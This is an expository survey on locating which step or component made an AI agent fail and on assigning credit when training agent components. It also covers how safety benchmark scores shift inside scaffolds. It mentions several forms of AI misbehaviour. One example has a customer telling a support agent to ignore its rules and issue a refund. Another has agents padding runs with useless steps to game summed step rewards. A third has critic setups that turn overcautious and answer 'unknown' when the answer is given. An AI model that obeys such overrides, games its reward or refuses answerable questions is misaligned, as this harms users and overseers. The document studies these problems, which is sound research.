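A rival definition picks the point of no return, the earliest step after which every continuation fails. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) applies it to customer-service agents by checking, after each change an agent makes to a database, whether the correct actions could still produce the right final state. In the example, the point of no return is step 7, because a perfect agent could still have booked 60 days at any time before then. If we count only the continuations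 this assistant would produce, it is step 6, because the scaffold books whatever the critic approves.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, would also choose step 6, because they look for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable and count a mistake as recoverable while a component responsible for catching it has yet to act. The definition matters in practice because blaming step 3 suggests improving the instructions for choosing a policy, while blaming step 6 suggests improving the critic.

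The decisive step and the point of no return can be far apart in real runs. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimates both for 47 coding runs by restarting the agent from successive steps and counting how often it still succeeds. In one 51-step run, the decisive step was step 12 and the point of no return was step 20. The agent first edited the code at step 31, and the first explicit sign of failure came at step 35. Across the 47 runs, the median decisive step came 28% of the way through.

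Many failed runs have no point of no return. Naagarajan and Streif checked 596 failed runs of one agent and found such a point in only 66 (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent gave up while the task was still possible. Under Who&When's definition, those runs can still have a decisive step, since the agent could have carried on. The proportion of failed runs with a point of no return was 2.3% for the same agent on retail tasks, 36.4% for that agent on airline tasks, and 87.4% for GPT-4.1 on a set of telecoms tasks.

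### Asking a language model to read the log

The Who&When benchmark came with tests of three ways to use a language model as the judge.

- *All at once*: the model reads the whole log and names the decisive step.
- *Step by step*: the model reads from the beginning and decides after each step whether the decisive mistake has just happened.
- *By halves*: the model says which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step remains.

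For a log of 64 steps, these methods take one question, up to 64 questions and six questions respectively.

Naagarajan and Streif report that the original step accuracy was only 25.5% on runs from automatically assembled teams of agents and 8.8% on runs from a hand-built system, where always naming the last step would have scored 12%. Liao and colleagues give the following percentages of correctly named steps when the judge doesn't know the right answer to the task.

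| Method | Hand-built system | Automatically assembled teams |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 4.2 | 19.1 |
| All at once | 5.2 | 15.9 |
| Step by step | 6.9 | 17.8 |
| By halves | 6.9 | 16.6 |
| EMFA | 32.8 | 50.0 |

EMFA, Liao and colleagues' own method, works backwards from the wrong answer to find the earlier outputs that fed into it, looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves, and shortlists at most four steps. A language model then judges whether correcting each step would have made the run succeed, but the method doesn't rerun the system with the correction to check. Naagarajan and Streif cite a slightly higher published result of 51.6% for the automatically assembled teams, so the best methods now find about half of the decisive steps in those teams' runs and a third in the other runs.

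EMFA's best results used GPT-4o, which is an old model. Three newer open models did worse with the same method, scoring 24.6% to 29.3% on the hand-built system, so a newer model isn't necessarily a better judge. Liao and colleagues did not try the strongest current models.

Training a model to find the step that made a run fail can help a great deal. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a model that scored 63.3% on the TracerTraj dataset, compared with 18.2% to 22.4% for the three original methods. The dataset comes from *AgenTracer* and was built by replaying failed runs and injecting faults into runs. The model learned from other examples in the same dataset, so part of its advantage may come from recognising the kinds of faults found there.

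Fuller logs also make the failing step easier to find. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it received, and Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes at least 21% of its failures impossible to attribute reliably. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs with each component's inputs, instructions and tool results. Their best log-reading method named the right step 17% of the time with outputs alone and 30% with the full record. It named the right component 54% of the time with outputs alone and 66% with the full record. Letting the judge also rerun parts of the system raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%.

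Some accuracy figures are a poor measure of how well a judge reads a log. On three of Naagarajan and Streif's datasets, always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, because most of the agents had given up and the labelling rule counted the point where they gave up as decisive. On failures where replay had confirmed a point of no return, always naming the last step did little better than chance. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend reporting how far a judge beats the best of three simple rules: always naming the first, middle or last step.

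A judge can also score lower because it defines the decisive step differently from the labellers. One language model agreed with the labels on 41% of a set of airline failures. When Naagarajan and Streif told it that giving up counts as the decisive step, agreement rose to 85%.

Human labels are uncertain as well. TraceElephant's annotators initially agreed on the decisive step at a level of 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Who&When Pro*, a larger successor to the original benchmark, avoids this problem by creating its own failures. Its builders replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly and then injected an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the runs that then failed, which left 12,326. These labels are well founded, but real agents' mistakes may be harder to spot than injected ones.

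### Replaying a run with one step changed

Counterfactual replay tests a suspected step directly.

1. Restore everything as it was just before the step, including files, databases and the agent's conversation so far.
2. Replace the step, for example by opening the Dublin policy instead of the London one.
3. Let the same agent continue to the end, and repeat this several times, because the outcome can vary between runs.
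4. Do the same with the original step left in place.
5. Compare the two success rates.

Suppose the assistant books the right number of days in 9 of 10 continuations with the Dublin policy and in 1 of 10 with the London policy. The difference of 80 percentage points is strong evidence that the choice of policy mattered. The individual success rates are still imprecise, with 95% intervals of roughly 60% to 98% for Dublin and 2% to 40% for London.

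*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes software that can change a run in five ways. At a given step, it can resample the agent's action from the same model, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the conversation so far, or switch to a different model from then on. Shah bases blame on resampling because it doesn't require anyone to supply a correct action. If resampling a step often makes the run succeed, the outcome was still open at that step.

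Redrawing a step also redraws every step after it, which makes it harder to tell which step made the run fail. Suppose the assistant opens the wrong policy at step 3 half the time, and the critic catches the mistake 5% of the time. Redrawing step 3 then rescues about 52% of runs, but so does redrawing step 1 or 2, because that also redraws step 3. Redrawing step 4, 5 or 6 rescues 5%, and redrawing step 7 rescues none.

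Shah blames the latest step whose effect is clearly above zero, which he calls the point of commitment. With 20 reruns per step, the critic's 5% would produce about one success, too few to distinguish from zero, so the rule gives step 3. With 400 reruns it would produce about 20 successes, and the rule would give step 6. The answer depends on the number of reruns unless the developer also sets a minimum effect size. The rule also picks out the last chance to save the run, whereas Who&When's definition picks out the first.

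A rule that names one step can't describe a failure that needed two mistakes. In one of Shah's artificial test cases, a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when sampled again.

| Bad steps kept as they were | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Neither | 9% |
| Either one alone | 30% |
| Both | 100% |

Keeping the bad version of one step raises the chance of failure by 21 points if the other step is redrawn, and by 70 points if the other step stays bad. The Shapley value averages these two figures, so each step gets 45.5 points, and together the steps account for the whole rise from 9% to 100%. Shah's estimates from repeated runs were close, at 44 and 45 points, with about zero for a third step that had no influence. Redrawing one step at a time would instead give the earlier step 91 points and the later one 70, for a total of 161 points, far more than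 the 91-point rise to be explained.

Shah tested these methods only on artificial cases with known answers. In his example of a real use, a customer tells a support agent to ignore its rules and issue a refund. The software traces the failure to the step where the agent decided to issue the refund, one step before it called the refund tool. The demonstrations use simulated tools, so they don't show how well the method works when tools have real side effects.

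### When one successful replacement is enough

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, use a more generous test. For each step, a language model that knows the run failed proposes three small corrections. If any one of them leads to success, the step receives a responsibility score of 1. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) on four benchmarks, from 21.9% on a set of hard search questions to 52.4% on school mathematics. (The published counts for the programming benchmark don't add up, so the total is approximate.)

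This rule can misidentify a harmless step as the cause of failure when the agent's later actions vary. If an agent would recover 20% of the time from some point with no correction, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Bonagiri and colleagues did not run unchanged steps for comparison, so we can't tell from their scores whether a correction helped or the agent succeeded by chance on another try.

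They also executed the corrected runs only for the programming tasks. On the other three benchmarks, a model predicted whether the correction would have worked, so the repairs there are partly judgements about a log and carry the same risk of error. The method may still be useful for suggesting fixes, since a developer can test each one before adopting it.

### Subtracting what the agent would have done anyway

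*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, October 2026) adds the missing comparison with the agent's original action. The benchmark gives a language model the full log of a failed run and asks it to pick one step and propose a replacement action. The original agent then continues the run five times from the replacement and five times from its original action. The score, called causal repair, is the difference between the two success rates.

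The runs come from a simulated online shop where agents issue refunds, handle product recalls and adjust stock. The environment is deterministic, so the software can rebuild any earlier state by replaying the recorded actions, and it checks that every tool result matches the original. Canale and Soulis used 62 failures that recurred in at least two of three fresh attempts. The table shows three models' answers for one run, in which an agent handling compensation for late deliveries sent an incomplete email or none.

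| Model and proposed action | Step | Success with replacement | Success with original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7: send a different email | 43 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1: look up an order | 34 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash: change a refund | 42 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

When Canale and Soulis chose steps at random and changed nothing, the agents still succeeded in 27.7% of continuations. A method that didn't compare results with those from the original action would count these successes as good diagnoses.

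Of the 13 models, Grok 4.7 had the highest average score (51.3 points) and Claude Haiku 5.5 the lowest (32.3). With only 62 failures, none of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The ranking also depends on settings, since Haiku reached 47.4 with a larger reasoning budget. Forcing GPT-6.1 Sol to choose the last step, a shortcut that works on some labelled datasets, lowered its score from 45.2 to 28.1.

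The model that agrees most with others about which step made a run fail isn't always the best at repairing the run. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step for 87% of the failures, more often than any other model, but ranked eighth for repair. A model can also choose different steps when asked about the same failure twice. GPT-6 Luna chose the same step both times for only 74% of failures.

Canale and Soulis also tested models as live supervisors, which, like critics, watch an agent while it works. The supervisor sees each irreversible action before it happens and may replace one, without knowing whether the run will fail. GPT-6.1 Sol did much worse in this role, with an effect of 30.6 points on the same failures. It tended to intervene early and make the agent read something, which left the later decision to the agent. The other three models tested in both roles showed no clear difference.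 DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open model, was statistically level with the best supervisor, so a developer shouldn't choose a supervisor by how well it explains failures afterwards.

### Whether the restored run matches the original

Researchers can't tell from a log alone whether something caused a failure or merely occurs in failed runs. In November 2026, Pakhomov and Nijkamp's *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* proposed a reporting standard for claims that an agent failed because of something in its history. Under the standard, researchers restore a working state from the middle of the run, change only the part of the history they blame, and let the agent continue. They also report a "replay certificate", which measures how closely an unchanged restored run matches the original, because a replay is only as reliable as the restored state.

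Their test shows why the measurement is needed. They saved an agent environment in 24 states, restored each one five times and continued with a fixed sequence of actions. The copies agreed with each other in all 24 states. But when tools failed at random 5% of the time, the copies differed from the original run in 9 states, and at a 20% failure rate they differed from it in 20 states. They hadn't saved the position of the random number generator that decided when a tool would fail. Saving that position as well removed every difference.

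Comparing copies with one another would have missed this fault, and so would comparing final results, because the final grades never differed. The fault therefore did no visible harm in this test, which involved no language model. It is still unknown whether such mismatches often lead to wrong conclusions about agents.

*ReplayRCA* already meets part of the proposed standard because it checks every recorded tool result before changing a step. This is much harder outside a simulation because a developer can restore a database from a backup, but can't unsend an email or restore earlier prices on a live website. In such cases, they can replay the run with recorded or simulated tool results, but only until the agent does something for which no recording exists.

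### Repairs, causes and cost

A step that can repair a run need not have caused the failure. Canale and Soulis acknowledge this with the example of an agent that doesn't read a policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy and correcting the refund would each repair the run, and their benchmark accepts either. In the leave example, replacing step 7 with a booking of 60 days would score perfectly, but the assistant would be just as likely to open the wrong policy next time.

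Testing the reverse as well gives stronger evidence. If opening the Dublin policy rescues the failed run, and opening the London policy makes a run that had been going well fail, then the choice of policy changes the outcome in both cases. *Who&When Pro* uses the second of these tests to create its labels.

Several steps in a run may qualify as the one that made it fail, or none may. Naagarajan and Streif report that 81.1% of the 143 logs in a benchmark called TRAIL contain more than one labelled error, with an average of four per log. For five of the 62 failures in *ReplayRCA*, no model found a single action that repaired the run. Some of those runs may contain independent mistakes that would each have caused failure alone. A developer can report the measured effect of every step tested instead of naming one step, and test pairs of steps when no single change works.

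Testing every step is expensive. Running five continuations with a replacement and five without it at each step of a 60-step run takes 600 continuations. Each covers half the run on average, so together they cost about as much as 300 full runs, or roughly $550 at the average price in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. Testing only four shortlisted steps would cost about $37, so reading the log first is useful even when the judge is often wrong, as long as its shortlist usually includes the right step.

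### Counting component faults over many runs

A developer can't tell which component to improve from one diagnosed failure, because the next failure may have a different cause. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) estimates each component's share of faults over many altered inputs. The system is given an original input and an altered version that should lead to the same result, such as the same photograph with fog added. Each component must pass a consistency check. An object detector, for example, must still find objects in almost the same places and give them the same labels.

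The failure contribution of component i, written FCᵢ, is the proportion of failed tests in which that component broke its own check. Dividing by the sum for all components gives its share of the blame:

αᵢ = FCᵢ / Σ FCⱼ.

Suppose 200 of the assistant's 1,000 tests with reworded requests fail. The retriever fails its check in 150 of those 200, the language model in 120 and the planner in 30, so their failure contributions are 0.75, 0.60 and 0.15. Dividing each by their sum, 1.5, gives the retriever a share of 50%, the model 40% and the planner 10%.

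However, a test counts as failed if any component fails its check, even if the final answer is right. The shares therefore measure how sensitive each component is to altered inputs, which may differ from its effect on the end result. A component can also be blamed for passing on an earlier fault. If the detector misses a sign in the fog, the classifier that should have read it never runs, and the method counts this against both. Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that their logs record observed dependencies, which may differ from causal ones.

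They applied the method to a rail-inspection system in which a detector finds signs and signals and passes them to specialised classifiers. The detector had the highest score for each of the ten kinds of image damage they list. The published scores for a single kind of damage add up to anything from 0.10 to 1.05, so they can't all be shares as the formula defines them, but they are a reason to examine the detector first. To test whether the detector causes the classifiers' faults, a developer could give the classifiers the detector's original output and see whether the faults disappear.

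### When a judge's reading is enough

Language models are often good enough at sorting failures into broad groups. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes AutoTriage, a judge that investigates failed programming runs by executing code and running tests, to help separate the agent's mistakes from defects in the task. Its agreement with human labels was 0.833, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.929 between human annotators. Weaker models too often attributed failures to the task and generated justifications for the agent's mistakes. Assigning a category is also easier than finding one decisive step among dozens.

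Reading the log is also enough when a wrong diagnosis would do little harm. If a judge's diagnosis is that the assistant may confuse office policies, the developer can add an instruction to check the employee's office and run the whole system on a new set of requests. That test shows whether the change helps, even if the diagnosis of the original run was wrong.

The developer needs to replay the run when someone will rely on the claim that a particular step caused the failure, for example to decide which team must rebuild its component, to label steps for training, or to explain an accident. The log reader can suggest a few steps, and the developer can test each one by replaying the run with that step changed and comparing the result with an unchanged continuation. If the developer can't restore the run's state, they should report the result as a likely explanation and say which definition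 of the decisive step they used.

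## Training each component on a signal that tracks the final outcome

Developers can also use credit to train components. If recall poorly predicts which passages help the company's assistant, they can train the retriever on a score that depends on the answers the assistant gives using those passages. The aim is to avoid self-defeating improvements by making a component's score rise only when the system does better.

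### A local reward for each component

Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *OPTIMAS*, give every component a local reward function, a small language model that reads the component's input and output and returns a number. They call the function aligned if, for any input x and any two outputs y⁺ and y⁻ of component k,

rₖ(x, y⁺) ≥ rₖ(x, y⁻) implies E[R | y⁺] ≥ E[R | y⁻],

where rₖ is the local reward, R is the grade of the final result, and E is the average over whatever the downstream components do. In other words, an output with a higher local reward must lead to a final result that is at least as good on average.

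The training data come from running the system onward. The system runs as far as component k, which produces two candidate outputs, and the remaining components then finish the job from each. Suppose the retriever returns two lists for the question about parental leave, and both contain the right page. The assistant answers correctly in 2 of 5 runs with the first list and in 4 of 5 with the second, which has fewer distractors. Recall is the same for both lists, but the second becomes the preferred output. Training then minimises

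−log σ(rₖ(x, y⁺) − rₖ(x, y⁻)),

which is 0.13 if the preferred output scores 2 points higher and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

These labels can be noisy. In one of their systems, Wu, Sarthi and colleagues count only one run for each candidate. If two outputs have true success rates of 60% and 40%, one run of each ranks them correctly 36% of the time and wrongly 16% of the time, and they tie the other 48%.

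Optimas then picks a component at random and adjusts it to raise its local reward. It adjusts model weights with reinforcement learning, and prompts and settings by search. Most of this work doesn't require running the whole system. Optimas keeps the change only if the whole system does better on a validation set of 20 tasks.

Each accepted change can make the other local rewards outdated. For example, if the assistant gets a language model that ignores distractors, longer lists of passages may work better, but the retriever's local reward will still penalise them. Downstream components may also receive kinds of input that their reward functions have never scored. Optimas therefore collects a few new pairs after each accepted change and trains the reward functions further.

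### Results on five systems

The table gives scores out of 100. MRR (mean reciprocal rank) is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct search result.

| Task and measure | What Optimas adjusted | Before | Best rival method | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation, accuracy | Model weights, a prompt | 21.2 | 21.9 | 24.2 |
| Medical questions, accuracy | Choice of models, prompts | 57.5 | 67.9 | 69.1 |
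| Biomedical search, MRR | Prompts, weights for combining scores | 40.7 | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| HotPotQA, F1 | Prompts, number of passages | 33.8 | 44.9 | 50.5 |
| Programming, pass rate | Prompts | 36.7 | 35.7 | 38.9 |

Of the methods tested on all five systems, only Optimas improved every one. Its reported average relative gain over the best baseline is 11.92%, but two of the comparisons don't use the best baseline. The recommendation figure compares Optimas with the unoptimised system, although a rival method scored higher, and the programming figure compares it with a rival, although the unoptimised system scored higher. Measured against the highest other score on each system, the average gain is about 10.6%.

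Two of the gains are also very small in absolute terms. The recommendation test has 99 cases, so Optimas made about three more correct recommendations than the unoptimised system. The programming test has 70 tasks, so the gain there is one or two programs.

The local rewards ranked pairs of outputs in the same order as the final results 78% of the time on average, compared with 49.5% for GPT-4o acting as a judge, which is no better than guessing. Agreement was highest for programming (91%) and recommendation (85%), where the system improved least, and lowest for medical questions (65%), where accuracy rose by almost 12 points. High agreement therefore doesn't guarantee a large gain, perhaps because some components have little room to improve. Within a single system, however, optimising the same component with a reward that tracked the final results more closely generally led to better final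 results.

The team also compared the two measures while varying how many passages the HotPotQA retriever returned.

| Passages | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local reward | 0.425 | 0.558 | 0.570 | 0.612 | 0.612 | 0.595 | 0.512 |
| Final score | 0.340 | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.360 | 0.365 | 0.357 | 0.347 |

The settings of 5, 10 and 15 passages rank highest on both measures, so the local reward would have narrowed the choice correctly. But the local reward ranks three passages fourth of the seven settings, even though that setting gave the worst final score. The final scores differ by only about 3 points, so some of this disagreement may be chance.

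Optimas changes one component at a time, so even with perfectly aligned local rewards, it can miss improvements that require changing several components together. Under certain assumptions, it provably converges to a point where no change to a single component helps. If a new planner and a new executor each made the system worse alone but better together, Optimas would reject both.

### Written feedback passed backwards

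A number can rank two outputs but doesn't explain how to improve either. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, use written criticism instead. In their simplest example, a language model answers a question using a prompt, and a second call evaluates the answer. TextGrad then makes three more calls:

1. Given the evaluation, how should the answer change?
2. Given that criticism, how should the prompt change?
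3. Rewrite the prompt accordingly.

In a larger system, each output receives criticism from every later component that used it, which takes at most one extra call per connection. The name refers to gradients, the numbers that show how to adjust each parameter of a neural network. Training also calculates these backwards from the output. In one reasoning task, the rewritten prompt included an instruction to list each item with its quantity before adding up the quantities, and accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9%.

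The criticism is a language model's opinion about what went wrong, and it can be wrong about which component failed. *TextResNet* (2026) describes feedback that mixes a component's own mistakes with mistakes in its input, so the optimiser can't determine which to correct. In long chains, according to *Textual Equilibrium Propagation for Deep Compound AI Systems* (2026), the feedback either grows too long or becomes too generic to use, sometimes with only 10 to 20 components. Lee and colleagues describe GASO, a successor to TextGrad that tries to account for interactions between inputs to the same component, which TextGrad neglects.

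In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether better prompts come from correct criticism. They optimised prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic, and in some trials deliberately gave the optimiser wrong answers to learn from. If the feedback worked like a gradient, this should have greatly reduced accuracy, but there was no significant drop on any of the three sets.

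Their explanation is that optimisation mostly adds general advice, such as reasoning step by step or not answering "unknown", and rarely uses anything specific to one question. The test could have missed moderate effects, since even its larger comparisons had only a 79% chance of detecting a large one. Removing the answers did lower accuracy on the logic puzzles. Still, the result shows that a prompt can improve even when the feedback used to revise it is based on false information.

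### Credit for steps in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model by making the choices that led to reward more likely. GRPO, a widely used method, runs the same task several times and gives every token in run i the same credit,

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + … + R_G)/G,

where Rᵢ is the run's reward and G the number of runs. If two of eight runs succeed, every token in a successful run gets +0.75 and every token in a failed run gets −0.25. In the failed leave booking, fetching the employee's record correctly would get the same −0.25 as opening the wrong policy.

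Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveys 69 papers on this problem. They estimate the value of a step in several ways:

- run the model onward from that point several times and average the results;
- train a second model to predict the eventual reward;
- ask a language model to judge the step;
- calculate Shapley values for parts of the run;
- measure how much the step raised the estimated probability of success.

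GiGPO, another method in the survey, needs no extra runs. It finds steps in different runs that started from the same state and compares what followed. Deciding when two states are the same is difficult. *Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that an agent can get identical observations after different amounts of progress on the task. For example, a household robot may see the same closed cupboard before and after it has found the mug.

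*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares alternatives from exactly the same history. Its method, C3, applies counterfactual replay to teams of agents. In the main experiment, one agent writes a plan for a mathematics problem and another writes the solution. C3 draws two plans for each problem and four solutions from each plan. A plan's credit is its share of correct solutions minus the other plan's share. If plan A leads to three correct solutions and plan B to one, plan A gets 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5 and plan B gets −0.5. C3 then compares each solution with the average of the other three from its plan, so a correct solution from plan A gets 1 − 2/3 = +0.33 and the wrong one gets 0 − 1 = −1.

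Before using the credit for training, the team checked it against a reference made from 16 new continuations of each alternative. C3's ranking, based on four continuations, had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference, close to the 0.73 correlation between two such references. A model trained on the same data to predict each message's value reached a correlation of only 0.29.

Training with C3 raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, to 82.8%, compared with 74.5% for a method that gives the whole run one score. On the easier GSM8K problems, both methods reached 93.4%. These tests limited each message to 512 tokens, so part of the gain may come from learning to finish within that limit.

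C3 can't rank messages that make little difference. When the team split the continuations in half and ranked the first agent's messages separately with each half, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.64 with two agents. It was 0.01 with ten agents, because the first message in that chain had almost no effect on the result.

### Accurate credit and better training

Replaying every decision takes a lot of compute. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, replay only some of a search agent's decisions and predict the credit for the rest. If d is the predicted credit, q the probability of replaying the decision and D the difference that the replay finds, the credit is d without a replay and d + (D − d)/q with one. With d = 0.2, q = 0.25 and D = 1, the credit is 0.2 three-quarters of the time and 3.4 otherwise. The credit averages 1, which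 equals D, but each individual value is far from it.

They measured the accuracy of the credit separately from its effect on training. In an artificial environment where they could calculate the exact credit, replay reduced the typical error from 0.116 to 0.067. Replaying decisions uniformly at random gave a slightly smaller error (0.065), but choosing them by their expected influence on training gave a more accurate training update.

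After full training, the agent answered 56.7% of HotPotQA questions correctly with complete evidence, 4.2 points more than a baseline with the same access to replays. After a single update from the same records, its advantage over a simpler calculation was only 0.12 points (95% interval −0.17 to 0.41). On MuSiQue, a harder set of questions, corrupting a fifth of the verifier's labels reduced the agent's score from 36.8% to 30.2%, almost the same as the baseline's 30.1%.

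### What a useful signal leaves open

A signal can improve training without correctly explaining why the system succeeds. Zhang sorts claims about credit by the evidence behind them. Rerunning from a restored state gives the strongest evidence, and C3 provides such evidence if the log contains everything that affects the rest of the run. Optimas's preference pairs also come from real reruns, but its local reward is only a prediction based on them. TextGrad's feedback is a judgement made without any reruns to test it.

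Logs alone may not show whether an action helps or harms. Suppose an agent searches when its index is up to date and otherwise answers from memory, and every run succeeds. The log doesn't record the state of the index. Memory might have failed on the questions where the agent searched, or searching might have failed on the questions it answered from memory. The logs would be identical, but searching is the better general policy in the first case and the worse one in the second.

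Even well-measured credit applies only to the conditions of the test. *MemCredit* (2026) replays an agent's decisions with and without a given memory, and treats the result as specific to the situation, the agent and the other memories present.

Components can also learn to exploit a signal. If an agent's reward is the sum of its step scores, the agent can raise it by adding safe but useless steps. Four steps scored 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 total 2.8, while two sound steps scored 0.8 each total 1.6, so the sum favours the four steps even though the last one may ruin the answer. PURE, a method in Zhang's survey, uses the lowest score instead, which favours the two sound steps by 0.8 to 0.1.

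A signal that tracks the outcome measure perfectly also reproduces that measure's faults. One of Optimas's local rewards scored short answers higher, and the optimised prompt then included an instruction to be brief. Brevity raises F1, which penalises extra words, but users may prefer a fuller answer.

### Checking that the whole system improves

A developer can test a training signal by optimising one component and running the whole system.

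1. Set aside tasks that play no part in training or in choosing between versions. Optimas's 20 validation tasks can't serve as this final test, because they decide which changes survive. If two equally good versions get different results on 4 of 20 tasks, the new one still comes out ahead 31% of the time.
2. Run the system onward from pairs of the component's outputs on some of these tasks, and count how often the signal prefers the output with the better result. Include pairs of similar quality, since those are the choices that training has to make.
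3. Optimise the component while keeping the others fixed.
4. Run the old and new systems on the remaining held-out tasks and compare them task by task. Confirming a gain of 3 points usually takes far more than 100 tasks.
5. Repeat the optimisation with a scrambled signal and the same budget. If the system improves just as much, the gain came from something other than the signal's information, as it may have in Melcer and colleagues' experiment.

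Step 4 establishes that there is a benefit, and step 5 tests whether the signal caused it. After replacing any other component, the developer should repeat step 2 before training on the old signal again.

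## How safety scores change when a model is placed inside a scaffold

A safety score from testing a language model alone is also a component score. Developers publish these scores with new models, and a company may rely on them when it builds an assistant. Whether the score holds for the assistant depends largely on what the scaffold adds. Scaffolds that only change how a model works through test questions can leave its average score almost unchanged, but models with tools carry out many requests they refuse in chat.

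### Six models in three scaffolds

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave six leading models the same test questions directly and through three scaffolds:

- *ReAct*, a loop in which the model reasons, can call a tool and reads the result;
- *multi-agent*, in which a second copy of the model criticises the first one's draft, and the first may revise it once;
- *map-reduce*, in which the model splits a question into smaller ones, separate calls ("workers") answer them, and a final call (the "reducer") combines the answers.

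He registered his hypotheses and analysis in advance, but added one benchmark and one model later. The revision of 1 October 2026 covers 60,112 scored answers, and its figures differ from those in earlier versions. The table gives the percentage of safe answers when the model is used directly and the change in percentage points with each scaffold.

| Benchmark | Direct use | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
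|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social bias) | 90.8% | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 83.5% | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench (refusing the right requests) | 74.5% | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| Sycophancy (not just agreeing with the user) | 33.8% | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| All four | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

Gringras decided beforehand to treat differences within 2 points as negligible. The 90% intervals for ReAct (−1.2 to −0.3) and the multi-agent scaffold (−1.4 to −0.3) lie within that margin. Map-reduce lowered the pooled score by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer in 14. Claude Opus 4.6 helped build the test software and was also one of the models tested, but the drop is still 5.6 points when its results are excluded.

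Only four of the twelve single-benchmark results meet the 2-point standard. The multi-agent scaffold looks harmless overall because its gains on TruthfulQA and sycophancy offset most of its loss on BBQ.

That loss probably reflects excess caution more than bias. BBQ describes a situation and asks about the people in it. When the passage doesn't contain the answer, the right choice is "unknown". With the critic, accuracy on those questions rose from 96.8% to 98.6%, but it fell from 84.9% to 67.9% when the passage did contain the answer. In a follow-up, Gringras kept the number of model calls the same and varied only the instructions for reviewing an answer. Instructions for a minimal review changed BBQ scores by less than 4 points. Instructions to search aggressively for bias lowered them for all six models, by 2 to 22 points, and "unknown" answers became more than three times as common where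 the passage gave the answer.

### The missing answer options

Map-reduce did badly partly because it rarely passed the answer options to its workers. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, but each worker received only its own sub-question. When Gringras traced 150 questions, the options appeared in 75 of the inputs to the splitting step but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to workers. The reducer received the options again, but it had to choose one using answers that the workers had mostly written without them.

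He then put the options back into every worker's prompt, using 100 questions from BBQ and 100 from TruthfulQA. The table gives the number of safe answers out of 200.

| Model | Direct use | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |
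| Total of 1,000 | 854 | 681 | 784 |

Restoring the options recovered 103 of the 173 lost answers, or about 60%. The new prompts also told workers to consider the options, and that instruction may account for some of the recovery.

Much of the drop in scores may therefore reflect a change in measurement rather than in the model's behavior. People rarely give an assistant lettered answer options, so a scaffold would seldom drop them in ordinary use. But a scaffold that drops answer options could also drop an important detail, such as that an employee works in Dublin.

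### Multiple-choice and open-ended questions

To see how much the format matters, Gringras gave five of the models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form.

| Benchmark | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI (not a safety test) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
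| MMLU (general knowledge, not a safety test) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Safety scores differ by about 5 to 20 points between multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and the format can change which model looks safest. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 led with multiple-choice questions (57.1% against 42.1% for Opus), while Opus led with open-ended ones (75.0% against 60.0%). These differences combine the effects of format and grading, because a program read the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones.

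They also don't explain the size of the map-reduce loss. Open-ended questions raised scores on BBQ and TruthfulQA, but map-reduce lowered them because it mixes the two formats, with workers answering freely and the reducer then having to pick an option. When every worker saw the full question, using several workers barely changed the results. On multiple-choice questions, the models gave 772 good answers out of 1,100 with or without several workers. On open-ended questions, the two counts were 837 and 843.

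Grading errors can be larger than any of these effects. In a side test, two ready-made agent frameworks seemed to differ by 48 points on the AI facts, but the scoring code had misread the pronoun "I" as an answer letter. Correcting this reduced the gap to 15 points.

### Opposite effects on two models

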